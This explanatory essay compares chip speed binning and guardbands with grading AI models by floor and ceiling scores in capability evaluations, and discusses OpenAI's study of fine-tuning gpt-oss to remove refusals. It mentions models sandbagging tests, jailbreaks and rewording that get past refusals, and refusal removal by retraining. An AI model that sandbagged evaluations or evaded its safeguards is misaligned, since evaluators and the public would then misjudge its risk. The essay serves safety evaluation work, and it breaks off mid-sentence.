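# Grading AI systems by worst-case tests, on the model of chip speed binning

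## How chips are tested and sorted by speed

Speed binning means testing finished computer chips for their highest working clock speed and sorting them into grades with different speed ratings and prices. Two processors rated at 2.6 and 3.0 GHz may share a design and a production line and differ only because of variation in manufacturing. The maker tests both, finds that one runs faster, and charges more for it. A rating has to hold in a hot machine with a weak power supply as well as in a cool one, so the maker bases it on the speed a chip reaches under unfavorable conditions, then sets it slightly lower in case the test was wrong.

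AI systems could be graded in a similar way. Testers would look for the conditions that are hardest for a system, measure its performance under them, subtract a margin for error, and assign the system to a tier that determines its permissions, safeguards or price. How useful chip grading is as a model for this depends on how chip makers actually do it, which is more complicated than a one-sentence summary suggests.

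### Why a chip has a top speed

A digital chip works in steps timed by a clock signal. At each tick, signals leave one set of registers (small memory cells) and pass through logic gates, which compute a result that another set of registers stores at the next tick. Gates take time to switch, and their output can be wrong until they finish. *Synchronous Timing Constraints* (Alterman, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives the example of an adder, whose sum bits are temporarily incorrect while carries ripple from one digit to the next. These errors do no harm as long as the signals reach their final values before the registers store them. The time the signals take to reach those values is called the settling time.

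A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the condition that the clock must meet. After a tick, the sending register needs a moment before its output changes (the register delay). The signals then need time to pass through the logic (the logic delay). Finally, the receiving register needs its input to hold still for a short while before the next tick (the setup time). So:

$$t_{\text{clock}} \geq t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

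The inequality must hold for every path from one register to another, and a large chip has a great many such paths. Since all the registers share one clock, the slowest path, which engineers call the critical path, limits the whole chip. The chip's top frequency is one divided by that path's total delay.

In an invented example, a chip's critical path has a register delay of 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a logic delay of 240 and a setup time of 30. The total is 310 picoseconds, so the chip can run at up to 3.23 billion ticks a second, or 3.23 GHz. Another path on the same chip might settle in 200 picoseconds and sit idle for the rest of each tick, so speeding up that path would not make the chip run any faster.

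The MIT lecture also gives an inequality for signals that change too soon after a clock tick and corrupt the value a register is still storing. The clock period does not appear in this inequality, so slowing the clock can't fix a chip that violates it. Such a chip is defective, and speed binning applies only to chips that work at some useful speed.

A chip that runs faster than its limit gives no warning. Each register stores whatever value is on the wire at the clock tick, and if that value is stale, the chip keeps computing with a wrong bit. The program may crash at once, or a number somewhere may be wrong. Testers therefore find the limit by comparing the chip's outputs with known correct answers.

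### What makes signals settle later

The 240 picoseconds of logic delay in the example is not a constant. Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops, and in most chips they also slow down as they heat up, though some speed up when hot. Microchip's *Timing Characteristics*, a data-sheet page for a family of programmable chips, lists the factors by which a designer should multiply every delay:

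| Core voltage | −55 °C | 25 °C | 85 °C | 125 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 V | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 V | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 1.6 V | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

Raising the temperature from 25 °C to 125 °C at 1.5 volts lengthens delays by about 20%. Lowering the voltage from 1.6 to 1.4 volts at 85 °C lengthens them by about 14%. The same circuit takes 58% longer under the slowest conditions in the table than under the fastest. Microchip bases its maximum delays on the lowest voltage, the highest temperature and the worst result of the manufacturing process.

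Voltage and temperature vary across a chip. *Parameter Variations and Impact on Circuits and Microarchitecture*, a 2003 Intel paper by Borkar, Karnik and colleagues, shows a processor with hot spots at 120 °C while its cache, the memory on the chip, stays near 70 °C. It also shows brief droops in the supply voltage, which slow the circuits.

The data matter too, because a slow path only limits the chip when some combination of inputs sends a change all the way along it. When an adder adds 1 to a binary number ending in 0, a single digit flips. When it adds 1 to a number made up entirely of ones, the carry has to travel through every position, and the last digit settles much later. *Improving Timing Verification and Delay Testing Methodologies for IC Designs* (Zeng, 2005), a dissertation based on experiments with a Motorola processor, points out that many of the slow paths in a circuit diagram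 have no combination of inputs that does this. A test that never uses the critical path will pass a chip at a speed it can't sustain.

Data also affect speed through the power supply, because busy circuits draw current and lower the voltage. Drake (2015), in *Variability Aware Circuit Design*, says this voltage noise depends heavily on the program and is affected by repetitive data patterns. In one of Drake's cases, two cores (the separate processing units of a chip) run the same code. Noise takes about 4 nanoseconds to travel from one core to the other, so if the second core starts 4 nanoseconds after the first, the first core's noise arrives just as the second core makes its own, and the voltage there drops furthest. Few people would think to write that test by hand. Kim (2013) describes a tool that automatically searches for the instruction sequence that causes the largest voltage drop,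 by repeatedly selecting among candidates.

Whether a chip works at a given speed can depend on the program it runs, as Intel found publicly with a 1.13 GHz processor. *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III* (Krewell, 2000) reports that the company recalled the chip less than a month after introducing it. Enthusiast websites had found that it failed to complete two jobs, the Sysmark2000 benchmark suite and a compilation of the Linux kernel. Intel's further testing showed that a significant number of the chips failed specific tests of this sort. The company planned an improved production screen, which suggests that the original one did not exercise whatever those two jobs did. Meanwhile, it could sell the same parts at 1.0 GHz, where its testing showed no such problem.

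### Why chips of one design differ

Copies of the same chip also differ from one another, because manufacturing leaves small differences in the dimensions and electrical properties of their transistors. Engineers call this process variation. Borkar and colleagues found that clock frequency varied by about 30% among processors from a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which a maker cuts many chips. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are switched off, varied about 20-fold.

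Borkar and colleagues trace the leakage to differences in transistors' channel length and threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. In the technology they studied, the threshold varied by only about 30 millivolts at three standard deviations. A low threshold makes a transistor both faster and leakier. They note that a maker may have to discard some of the fastest chips for leaking too much, along with chips that are too slow to sell.

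The differences also exist within a chip, so the critical path can vary from copy to copy. Designs with many nearly critical paths are affected more, because at least one of those paths is more likely to come out slow. On Intel's test chips, both the average frequency and the spread between chips fell as the number of critical paths rose, levelling off at about 14 paths. Zeng also considers random defects. A tiny flaw in a wire can add delay anywhere, so a path that no designer worried about can become the critical one. Such a chip still works, but it belongs in a lower grade than its neighbours.

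This spread is partly an opportunity for the maker. If all chips had to carry one rating, the slowest acceptable chip would set it, and the maker would earn nothing for the extra speed of the others. *Variation-Aware Speed Binning of Multi-core Processors* (Sartori, Pant and colleagues) observes that binning lets processor designers aim at typical manufacturing results, whereas designers of chips for a single application aim at the worst case. *Coproduct Technologies* (Chen, Tomlin and Wang) states that grading in any industry needs customers who will pay more for better units and a producer who can tell the units apart. Price differences between processors have been large. *On-Chip Structures for Fmax Binning and Optimization* (Zhang, Ren and Su, 2022) gives the example of two processor lines, one from Intel and one from AMD, in which the fastest parts cost about three times as much as the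 slowest.

### From test to grade

A test pattern is a sequence of input bits for which the correct output is already known. A machine feeds these patterns to the chip at a chosen clock frequency and compares the chip's outputs with the correct ones. If they all match, the machine raises the frequency and tests again, until an output is wrong. Engineers call the highest passing frequency Fmax.

The patterns can come from functional or structural tests. Functional tests run the chip in its normal mode, much as a customer would. Zeng counts this as their great advantage, but they take a lot of work to write, they need expensive test machines, and there is no formal measure of how well they assess a complex chip's true speed. Structural tests instead load bits slowly into the registers through special test circuitry, run the clock for one or two cycles at full speed, and read the registers out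 again. Software can generate these tests automatically and cover the whole design. Zhang and colleagues also describe a newer approach, in which sensors on the chip measure the delay of critical paths directly.

The choice of test pattern affects the result. Zeng measured 14 chips with several kinds of pattern and found that structural tests of simple register-to-register paths ran about 20% faster than the functional tests. Most of the slow paths on this processor went through its memory blocks, which the simple tests left out.

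Test time costs money, so makers also care about the order in which they test frequencies. According to Sartori and colleagues, most industrial schemes step through the frequencies one by one. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, needs three tests to sort a chip into one of eight grades. It assumes that a chip that works at one frequency also works at all lower ones. In *IC Performance Prediction for Test Cost Reduction*, Lee, Walker and colleagues compared orders of testing for an AMD processor with three grades. Starting with the slowest grade and working up took 2.94 tests per chip on average. Starting with the fastest and stopping at the first pass took 1.89, because most chips belonged in the upper two grades. They would have started with the slowest grade early in production, when many chips are slow.

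The right way to grade a chip with several cores depends on what the buyer will run. If four cores reach 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.7 GHz, the cautious rating is 2.7 GHz, the speed at which all of them work. Sartori and colleagues compared this rating with the sum of the cores' speeds in simulations of 64-core chips. When a program was split into parts that wait for each other, the slowest core held up the rest, and the cautious rating predicted performance better, provided there were enough grades. The sum was the better predictor when the cores ran unrelated programs.

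Chip makers then leave a safety margin, called the guardband, between the measured speed and the grade to cover errors and untested conditions. Zeng describes it as "a hedge against speed binning errors" and explains that makers would rather grade a chip too low than too high, because selling a fast chip for less than it could have brought in is better than having a slow one fail in a customer's machine and come back. In Zeng's illustration, a chip that measures around 1,030 MHz is sold as a 1.0 GHz part, with a guardband of 3%. In the experiment with 14 chips and two grades, the upper grade had a guardband of 36 MHz, and three chips that beat the upper rating by less than that went into the lower grade.

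Drake's slides describe the conventional guardband as a fixed, conservative margin for potential worst-case conditions. This single margin therefore has to cover both measurement error and conditions nobody measured, which are quite different things to estimate.

Under good conditions, the critical path of the invented chip from earlier took 310 picoseconds, for a top speed of 3.23 GHz. Suppose low voltage and heat make the logic 10% slower and, for simplicity, don't change the register delay or setup time. The total becomes 40 + 264 + 30 = 334 picoseconds, and the top speed falls to 2.99 GHz. A 3% guardband lowers it to 2.90 GHz. The maker sells grades of 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0 GHz and puts each chip in the highest grade it still meets, so this one sells as a 2.8 GHz chip.

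At 2.8 GHz each tick lasts 357 picoseconds, which leaves the buyer 23 picoseconds to spare in bad conditions and 47 in good ones. That slack comes partly from the guardband and partly from the gap between 2.8 and 2.9 GHz, which exists only because the maker offers no grade in between. The guardband did not affect this chip's grade, since 2.99 GHz already misses the top grade, 3.0 GHz. If the logic had slowed by 9% instead of 10%, the chip would have reached 3.02 GHz in the test, and the guardband alone would have kept it out of the top grade.

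### Testing in one condition and predicting the rest

In the example, the maker measures the chip under bad conditions, but makers often don't. Heating every chip, lowering its voltage and rerunning all the patterns takes time on expensive machines, and a factory has many chips to test. Zeng's 14 chips were tested at 1.3 volts and room temperature.

Yi and Marquis's *Processor IC performance metric*, a patent that AMD obtained in 2002, explains how to use a convenient test to rate a processor for conditions that are harder to test. According to the patent, most processors have a maximum frequency specified at the highest operating temperature and the lowest supply voltage. But a factory's automatic testers may have less electrical noise, cleaner clock signals and a steadier power supply than a customer's machine, all of which make the chip seem faster than it would be in use.

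Their solution starts with a sample of chips, which the engineers run on both the factory tester and an ordinary PC motherboard. They vary one quantity at a time (frequency, temperature or voltage), hold the other two fixed, and note where each chip fails. Each chip then gives one point on a graph, such as its top frequency on the tester against the highest temperature it survived on the motherboard. The slope of the line through the points gives the conversion factor between degrees and megahertz. After that, the maker can measure each production chip once and calculate how fast it should run at a different temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 10 °C of extra heat lowers a chip's top frequency by 4 MHz. A chip that reaches 300 MHz on the tester at 35 °C should then reach 280 MHz at 85 °C, so the maker can grade it without heating it.

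In the patent's data, the method projected that all of the chips would meet 233 MHz at 2.1 volts and 85 °C, and that 28% would meet 300 MHz at the same temperature and a slightly lower voltage. Those 28% could therefore carry a speed rating 29% higher than the one every chip could meet. For most of the conditions the rating covers, though, a chip's speed is inferred from one measurement of that chip and a relationship that held for other chips of the same design. A chip with an unusual defect, or one whose critical path responds to heat differently from those in the sample, would get the wrong correction.

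Lee and colleagues used prediction more cautiously. Their AMD processor had small test structures in one corner, including ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that oscillate at a rate indicating how fast the transistors switch. They used inexpensive measurements of these structures to build a statistical model of the chip's top speed, fitting it on half of a sample of 2,780 chips and checking it on the other half. The error stayed within about 5% either way, which is large when grades are close together; the 2.8 and 3.0 GHz grades of the invented chip are only 7% apart. But the model only chose which grade to test first, and a chip still had to pass a real test to be placed in that grade. If the prediction was too high, the chip needed one more test. If it was too low, a good chip stayed in a lower grade, which happened to fewer than 2% of the chips in the best version. The average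 number of tests per chip fell from 1.89 to 1.05.

Yi and Marquis replaced the test at the rated condition with a prediction. The prediction can err in either direction, so the guardband has to cover the dangerous errors. Lee and colleagues used prediction to save time but still ran the test, at least under one condition.

A maker's published figures for a whole grade similarly begin as predictions and are later based on measurements. AMD's *Versal Prime Series Data Sheet* (2025) describes several stages for the timing figures of each speed grade of a programmable chip. Figures for engineering samples are based only on simulation, and AMD warns that they may understate some delays. Pre-production figures are based on nearly complete measurements of real chips. AMD releases production figures once it has measured enough chips from numerous production lots, and it states that these figures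 do not under-report any delays. The slowest grades usually reach the production stage first.

### Selling fast chips in slow grades

However accurate the test, a chip's grade also depends on the orders the maker has to fill. A production line rarely turns out fast and slow chips in the proportions customers want. When there are too few slow chips to meet demand for the cheaper model, the maker can relabel fast ones as the lower grade. *Semiconductor inventory management with multiple grade parts and downgrading*, a study from IBM Research, treats this as an ordinary part of planning and calculates how many chips to build, assuming that surplus high-grade parts can fill orders for lower grades.

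That policy isn't always the most profitable. *Managing supply risk for vertically differentiated co-products* (2014) considers the case where some customers would pay for the better model if the cheap one were out of stock. A maker that expects this may earn more by holding back some of the cheap stock. The same chip, with the same test result, may be labelled differently under the two policies.

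Demand can also change which chips are good enough to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly says it boosted yields* (April 2026) relayed an account by the analyst Ben Bajarin, who had asked Intel's investor relations team about an unexpected rise in profit margins. According to Bajarin, the rise came partly from selling chips from the edges of Intel's wafers, where quality tends to be lower. Some of these might have been scrapped in a weaker market, but customers short of processors were buying nearly everything, so Intel sold them as lower-grade chips.

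A chip's grade also depends on properties other than speed. TechSpot's *Chip binning* mentions that makers sell processors with a faulty built-in graphics circuit as models without graphics.

A chip's rated speed is a lower limit on how fast it can run and a poor estimate of its maximum. A buyer can't tell from the label whether a processor sold at 2.8 GHz failed at 3.0, passed with less margin than the guardband requires, or passed easily but was sold as the cheaper model because orders for it were high.

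## What a worst-case grade would mean for an AI system

The nearest equivalent of a chip's speed test for an AI model is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do in some domain. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as fixing reported faults in real software or answering graduate-level science questions, and count how many it completes. A score of 62% means the model completed 62% of those tasks with the instructions, tools and computing budget the testers gave it.

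AI developers already use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Several have published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider too risky without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. A model with one of these capabilities needs stronger protections, so each framework is in effect a simple tier system.

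The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry association, describes three common ways of checking a model against a threshold. If the model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer judged safe, testers can infer that it is no more dangerous. They can also test for one skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. Or they can simulate much of the attack by having novices carry out a sequence of steps with and without the model and measuring how much it raises their success rate.

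### Drawing out a model's best performance

All these results depend on how hard the testers try to get good work out of the model. In a basic programming test, they might paste in a problem and mark the first answer. With more effort, they could give the model a command line to run its code, let it read the error messages and try again, and have it produce several solutions and choose the best. The same model may solve far more problems in the second test.

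This effort is called capability elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or break up a task, giving it tools, choosing among several of its answers, running it in a scaffold (software that guides it through repeated steps), and having copies of it criticize one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation would have. A tester who leaves them out may therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled user could do with the model.

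*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with the elicitation used. In the paper's illustration, a test has nine settings, and each captures 95% of the performance that the best choice would give. The whole test would then capture only 63%, or 39% if each setting captured 90%. This assumes that the losses multiply independently, and the paper notes that in practice one setting can partly make up for another. Readers often can't tell how large the loss was. In the paper's audit of academic papers, only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off.

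A low score can also have causes other than low ability. The model may have refused to answer or sandbagged, which means deliberately underperforming. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check for both before concluding that a model lacks a skill.

### Floor and ceiling

A chip's worst case is the condition in which it runs slowest, because the buyer wants a speed it can sustain in all conditions. The buyer of an AI system may want similar assurance, for example that it will process insurance claims correctly even when customers write badly and documents arrive out of order. For misuse, such as a cyberattack, the worst case is instead the condition in which the model helps most, so a safety grade should reflect how well it performs when a skilled person uses it.

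The two meanings of "worst case" correspond to two numbers. Let $S$ be a stated set of test conditions, and let $s(c)$ be the model's score under condition $c$. Then:

$$\text{floor}(S) = \min_{c \in S} s(c) \qquad\qquad \text{ceiling}(S) = \max_{c \in S} s(c)$$

The floor is the lowest score under any condition in the set, and the ceiling is the highest. The invented chip in the previous section had a floor of 2.99 GHz and a ceiling of 3.23 GHz, and its maker based the rating on the floor.

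Suppose testers run a model on the same programming tasks under four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One-line prompt, no tools | 35% |
| Detailed prompt, no tools | 50% |
| Detailed prompt and a command line | 62% |
| Scaffold with tools and several attempts | 71% |

The boundary between two tiers is at 60%. The model belongs in the lower tier if it is graded by its floor, 35%, since a buyer who needs 60% can't count on getting it under all four conditions. It belongs in the upper tier if it is graded by its ceiling, 71%, since anyone who builds the scaffold can use the model to complete well over 60% of the tasks. Both grades are correct, so a rule that places models by "worst-case performance" could put this one in either tier unless it specifies the floor or the ceiling.

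Many benchmarks instead report an average. For these four scores it is 54.5%, which is almost 20 points above what a buyer can rely on and more than 16 below what a determined user can achieve. Each score is itself an average over tasks and can hide just as much variation. A model that scores 62% might complete 94% of the tasks in one half of the set and 30% in the other. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) deals with this by treating a capability as a stable pattern across groups of test items that share a type of task, a background and a required form of output. Testers can calculate a floor and a ceiling for each group.

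The choice between floor and ceiling also affects how testers should treat a failed attempt. Suppose an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. Testers measuring the floor should count the failure, because the buyer's agent will meet CAPTCHAs too. If they are measuring the ceiling, a person should solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on, because a misuser would do the same. Similarly, a refusal to do legitimate work lowers the floor, but it is weak evidence about the ceiling if rewording the request could get around it.

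*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of human help when the aim is to find the upper limit of what agents can do. In the paper's experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were. The run cost about $1,000. Development took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The single success showed that the task was feasible but, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, not how often a typical attempt would succeed. A buyer would need repeated runs to learn that.

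### What an untested condition does to the grade

Testers can't try everything, so they measure some smaller set of conditions $T$ taken from the set $S$ that the grade is meant to cover. Leaving conditions out can only move the results in one direction:

$$\text{floor}(T) \geq \text{floor}(S) \qquad\qquad \text{ceiling}(T) \leq \text{ceiling}(S)$$

Testing an AI system on only part of a set of cases tends to overstate its lowest score on the full set and understate its highest, because the untested cases can widen the range of scores but can't narrow it.

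Suppose the example had a fifth, untested condition, in which users write their requests in a language the model handles poorly, and the model would have scored 28% under it. The true floor is then 28%, 7 points below the reported 35%, and the ceiling is still 71%. If the untested condition was instead a better scaffold, with which the model would have scored 78%, the true ceiling is 78% and the floor is still 35%. Neither score changes the model's tier if the only boundary is at 60%. But with a boundary at 30%, the 28% score would move the model down a tier when it is graded by its floor, and with a boundary at 75%, the 78% score would move it up a tier when it is graded by its ceiling.

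Setting the floor too high is unsafe because a buyer then relies on the system for work that it will fail at under some conditions. Intel made this mistake with its 1.13 GHz Pentium III. Setting the ceiling too low is also unsafe because a developer may release a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

A safety margin has to allow for these errors. Testers would subtract a margin from an AI system's floor, as chip makers do with the guardband, but add one to its ceiling. In the example, margins of 5 points would lower the floor to 30% and raise the ceiling to 76%. Neither margin would be enough to cover the missing conditions.

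Random error has the opposite effect. If a model's true score is 50% under each of two conditions, and testers use 100 different questions for each, the higher result will on average be about 53% and the lower about 47%, just by chance. Taking the lowest and highest results therefore makes the measured floor a little too low and the measured ceiling a little too high, which is the safe direction for both. Using more questions shrinks this effect but doesn't correct for conditions the testers left out.

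Tests are better at ruling out a good grade than at proving one. If a model completes a task, its ceiling must be at least that high, but if it fails, testers might have missed the right prompt or tool. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that behavioral tests give no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. For the floor, one bad result proves that it is low, but no number of good results can rule out a condition in which the model would do worse.

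The set $S$ also needs limits, or both numbers become useless. Almost any model will score 0% if its tools are broken or its instructions tell it to answer wrongly, and 100% if the prompt contains the answers. Chip makers avoid this problem by rating a processor for a stated range of conditions, such as temperatures up to 85 °C. The natural limit for an AI system's floor is the range of uses that the seller promises to support, and the natural limit for its ceiling is what a particular kind of misuser could do. The AI Security Institute considers how malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject expertise and the computing power they can afford. A model can therefore have a lower ceiling for an amateur with a chat window than for a well-funded group that can retrain it for harmful purposes.

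### How export controls grade chips for danger

The United States already grades some computer chips by the highest performance they could theoretically reach, rather than by the speed their makers guarantee to customers. It uses this measure to restrict exports of powerful AI chips, partly to keep them out of military use.

This approach is older than the current concern about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, replaced one theoretical measure of computers, "Composite Theoretical Performance", with another, "Adjusted Peak Performance". For AI chips the measure is now total processing performance, or TPP. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the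 definition:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their totals.

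The definition uses the higher figure at almost every step. It counts the maximum theoretical rate, taken to be the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its published material. If the chip reaches different totals at different bit lengths, the largest one counts. The exception is for chips that can work faster on sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zero. Only their performance on dense data counts, so even this ceiling is a maximum over a stated set of conditions.

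The thresholds combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters:

| Export category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centers. The government tightened its controls again in November 2026, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to these thresholds among the main revisions.

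Real programs may never reach a chip's theoretical peak, so the measure can overstate how much useful work the chip will do. It still makes sense as a measure of danger, because no program can exceed the peak, and a regulator can't know which programs a foreign buyer will run or how well the buyer's engineers will tune them.

Export controls differ from speed binning most clearly in what a testing laboratory has to confirm. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US government considers applications to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, individually instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter must meet several other conditions. One of these is that an independent American laboratory must confirm that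 the chips' performance is "at or below" the figures in the application. A customer would want the opposite assurance, that performance is at or above the figures on the label.

The export rule has a big advantage over any ceiling for AI models because engineers can calculate a chip's peak from its design. They multiply the number of arithmetic units by what each can do in a second, so they don't have to search for the program that gets the most out of the chip. No one has a comparable formula for the most an AI model can do on a task, so testers have to look for the best conditions and can't be sure they have found them.

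### Sorting items and grading one model

Chips of the same design differ, so testing one doesn't establish the grade of another. The January 2026 export rule lets the laboratory test a representative sample from each batch, which works only to the extent that the sample resembles the rest of the batch.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Every exact copy has the same weights, so a developer who runs a million copies doesn't need to sort them. The variation comes from how people use the model: what they ask, which tools they connect, how much computation they allow and whether they train it further. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that smaller details, such as the prompt format, the random seed and even the hardware, could change the ranking of leading models on mathematical reasoning.

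Testing one copy therefore covers all the others, as long as nobody changes the model afterwards. This makes expensive tests affordable, because an AI developer can spend weeks testing one model and apply the result to every copy. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one particularly demanding trial, in which Anthropic's agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), at about $20,000. But a mistake in the grade also applies to every copy and affects every user, whereas misgrading one processor affects only the customer who has it. In this respect, grading an AI model is more like publishing the data sheet for a whole product line than like binning individual chips.

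Identical copies can still do more together than one can alone, so the test conditions should include the number of copies. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that coordinated hundreds of agents to write a web browser with a million lines of code. Export controls now also count chips together. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; the November rule) restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold.

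A developer can also create something like bins by restricting the conditions under which customers use a model. In the earlier example, the model scored 35% and 50% in the two conditions without tools, and 62% and 71% in the two with tools. A version sold with no tools and no way to add them would have a ceiling of 50%, below the 60% boundary. Another version that always comes with those tools and a detailed prompt would have a floor of 62%, so a buyer who needs 60% could use it. Both products have the same weights, so the tier must apply to the whole system, including its limits on use.

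Those limits have to hold in practice. Customers may be unable to connect a command line if they can use the restricted version only through the developer's website. But if they can download the weights, they can add any tools, and the ceiling returns to at least 71%.

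## The case for grading by the most a model can be made to do

People who download a model's weights can add tools to it and train it further, and a modest amount of training can remove its refusals. Testers who give plain prompts to the released version are then measuring a model that a serious misuser would not use.

The main reason to grade AI systems for danger by the most they can be made to do is that refusals can mask their abilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score zero on a test of weapons knowledge even if it could answer every question correctly. Someone could still get its help by jailbreaking it (using prompts designed to defeat its refusals) or by splitting a dangerous job into harmless-looking questions. Models that run only on their developers' servers have this problem too. In a crowd-sourced competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000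 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

Attackers will also try harder than routine testers do. A tester with dozens of benchmarks to run may give each question one prompt and one attempt. Someone who wants to break into a particular company can spend months on prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and needs to succeed only once. The Frontier Model Forum notes that overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running some extra tests, so developers may choose to examine more models than strictly necessary.

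### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, and they described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Other developers had estimated the risk of such releases by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change.

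The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The researchers then acted as this attacker, with the same methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

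The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing desired answers. In this case, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An attacker can therefore remove refusals this way without making the model less capable.

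Next they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at cybersecurity. The biology version practiced answering specialist questions and researching answers with a web browser. The cybersecurity version practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

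The researchers wanted to know whether either version came near the risk level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. Because no benchmark measures that directly, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. For cybersecurity they used ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

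### What retraining changed

The biggest change came on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer them and scored zero. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

Other tests gave less alarming results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists several expert scores for comparison. In its table, a "strong expert" is one at the 80th percentile of those tested.

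| Biology test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on rarely published know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

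The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which uses the final version of gpt-oss instead of a slightly earlier one, o3 scored higher on all four. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the retrained model and o3 scored about the same on average.

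In cybersecurity, retraining raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score was still three points below o3's, according to OpenAI's card. Every model scored 0% without hints on tests in five simulated computer networks, which required it to plan and carry out a whole intrusion.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and to better use of the browser. Neither change helped much in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had never refused those tests and browsing was of little use in them. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and found something helpful in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

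The released model's score was therefore a very poor guide to its ceiling in biology and a fairly good guide in the other domain. Together, the two results support testing the ceiling, though less strongly than the biology result does alone. A tester who sees a low score can check whether the model refused, but has to train the model further to find out how much that would raise the score.

The team tried other ways to improve the cybersecurity results, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't help either.

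Attackers can also simply keep trying. OpenAI's usual score counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and more attempts would raise it. Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to this formula, where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts:

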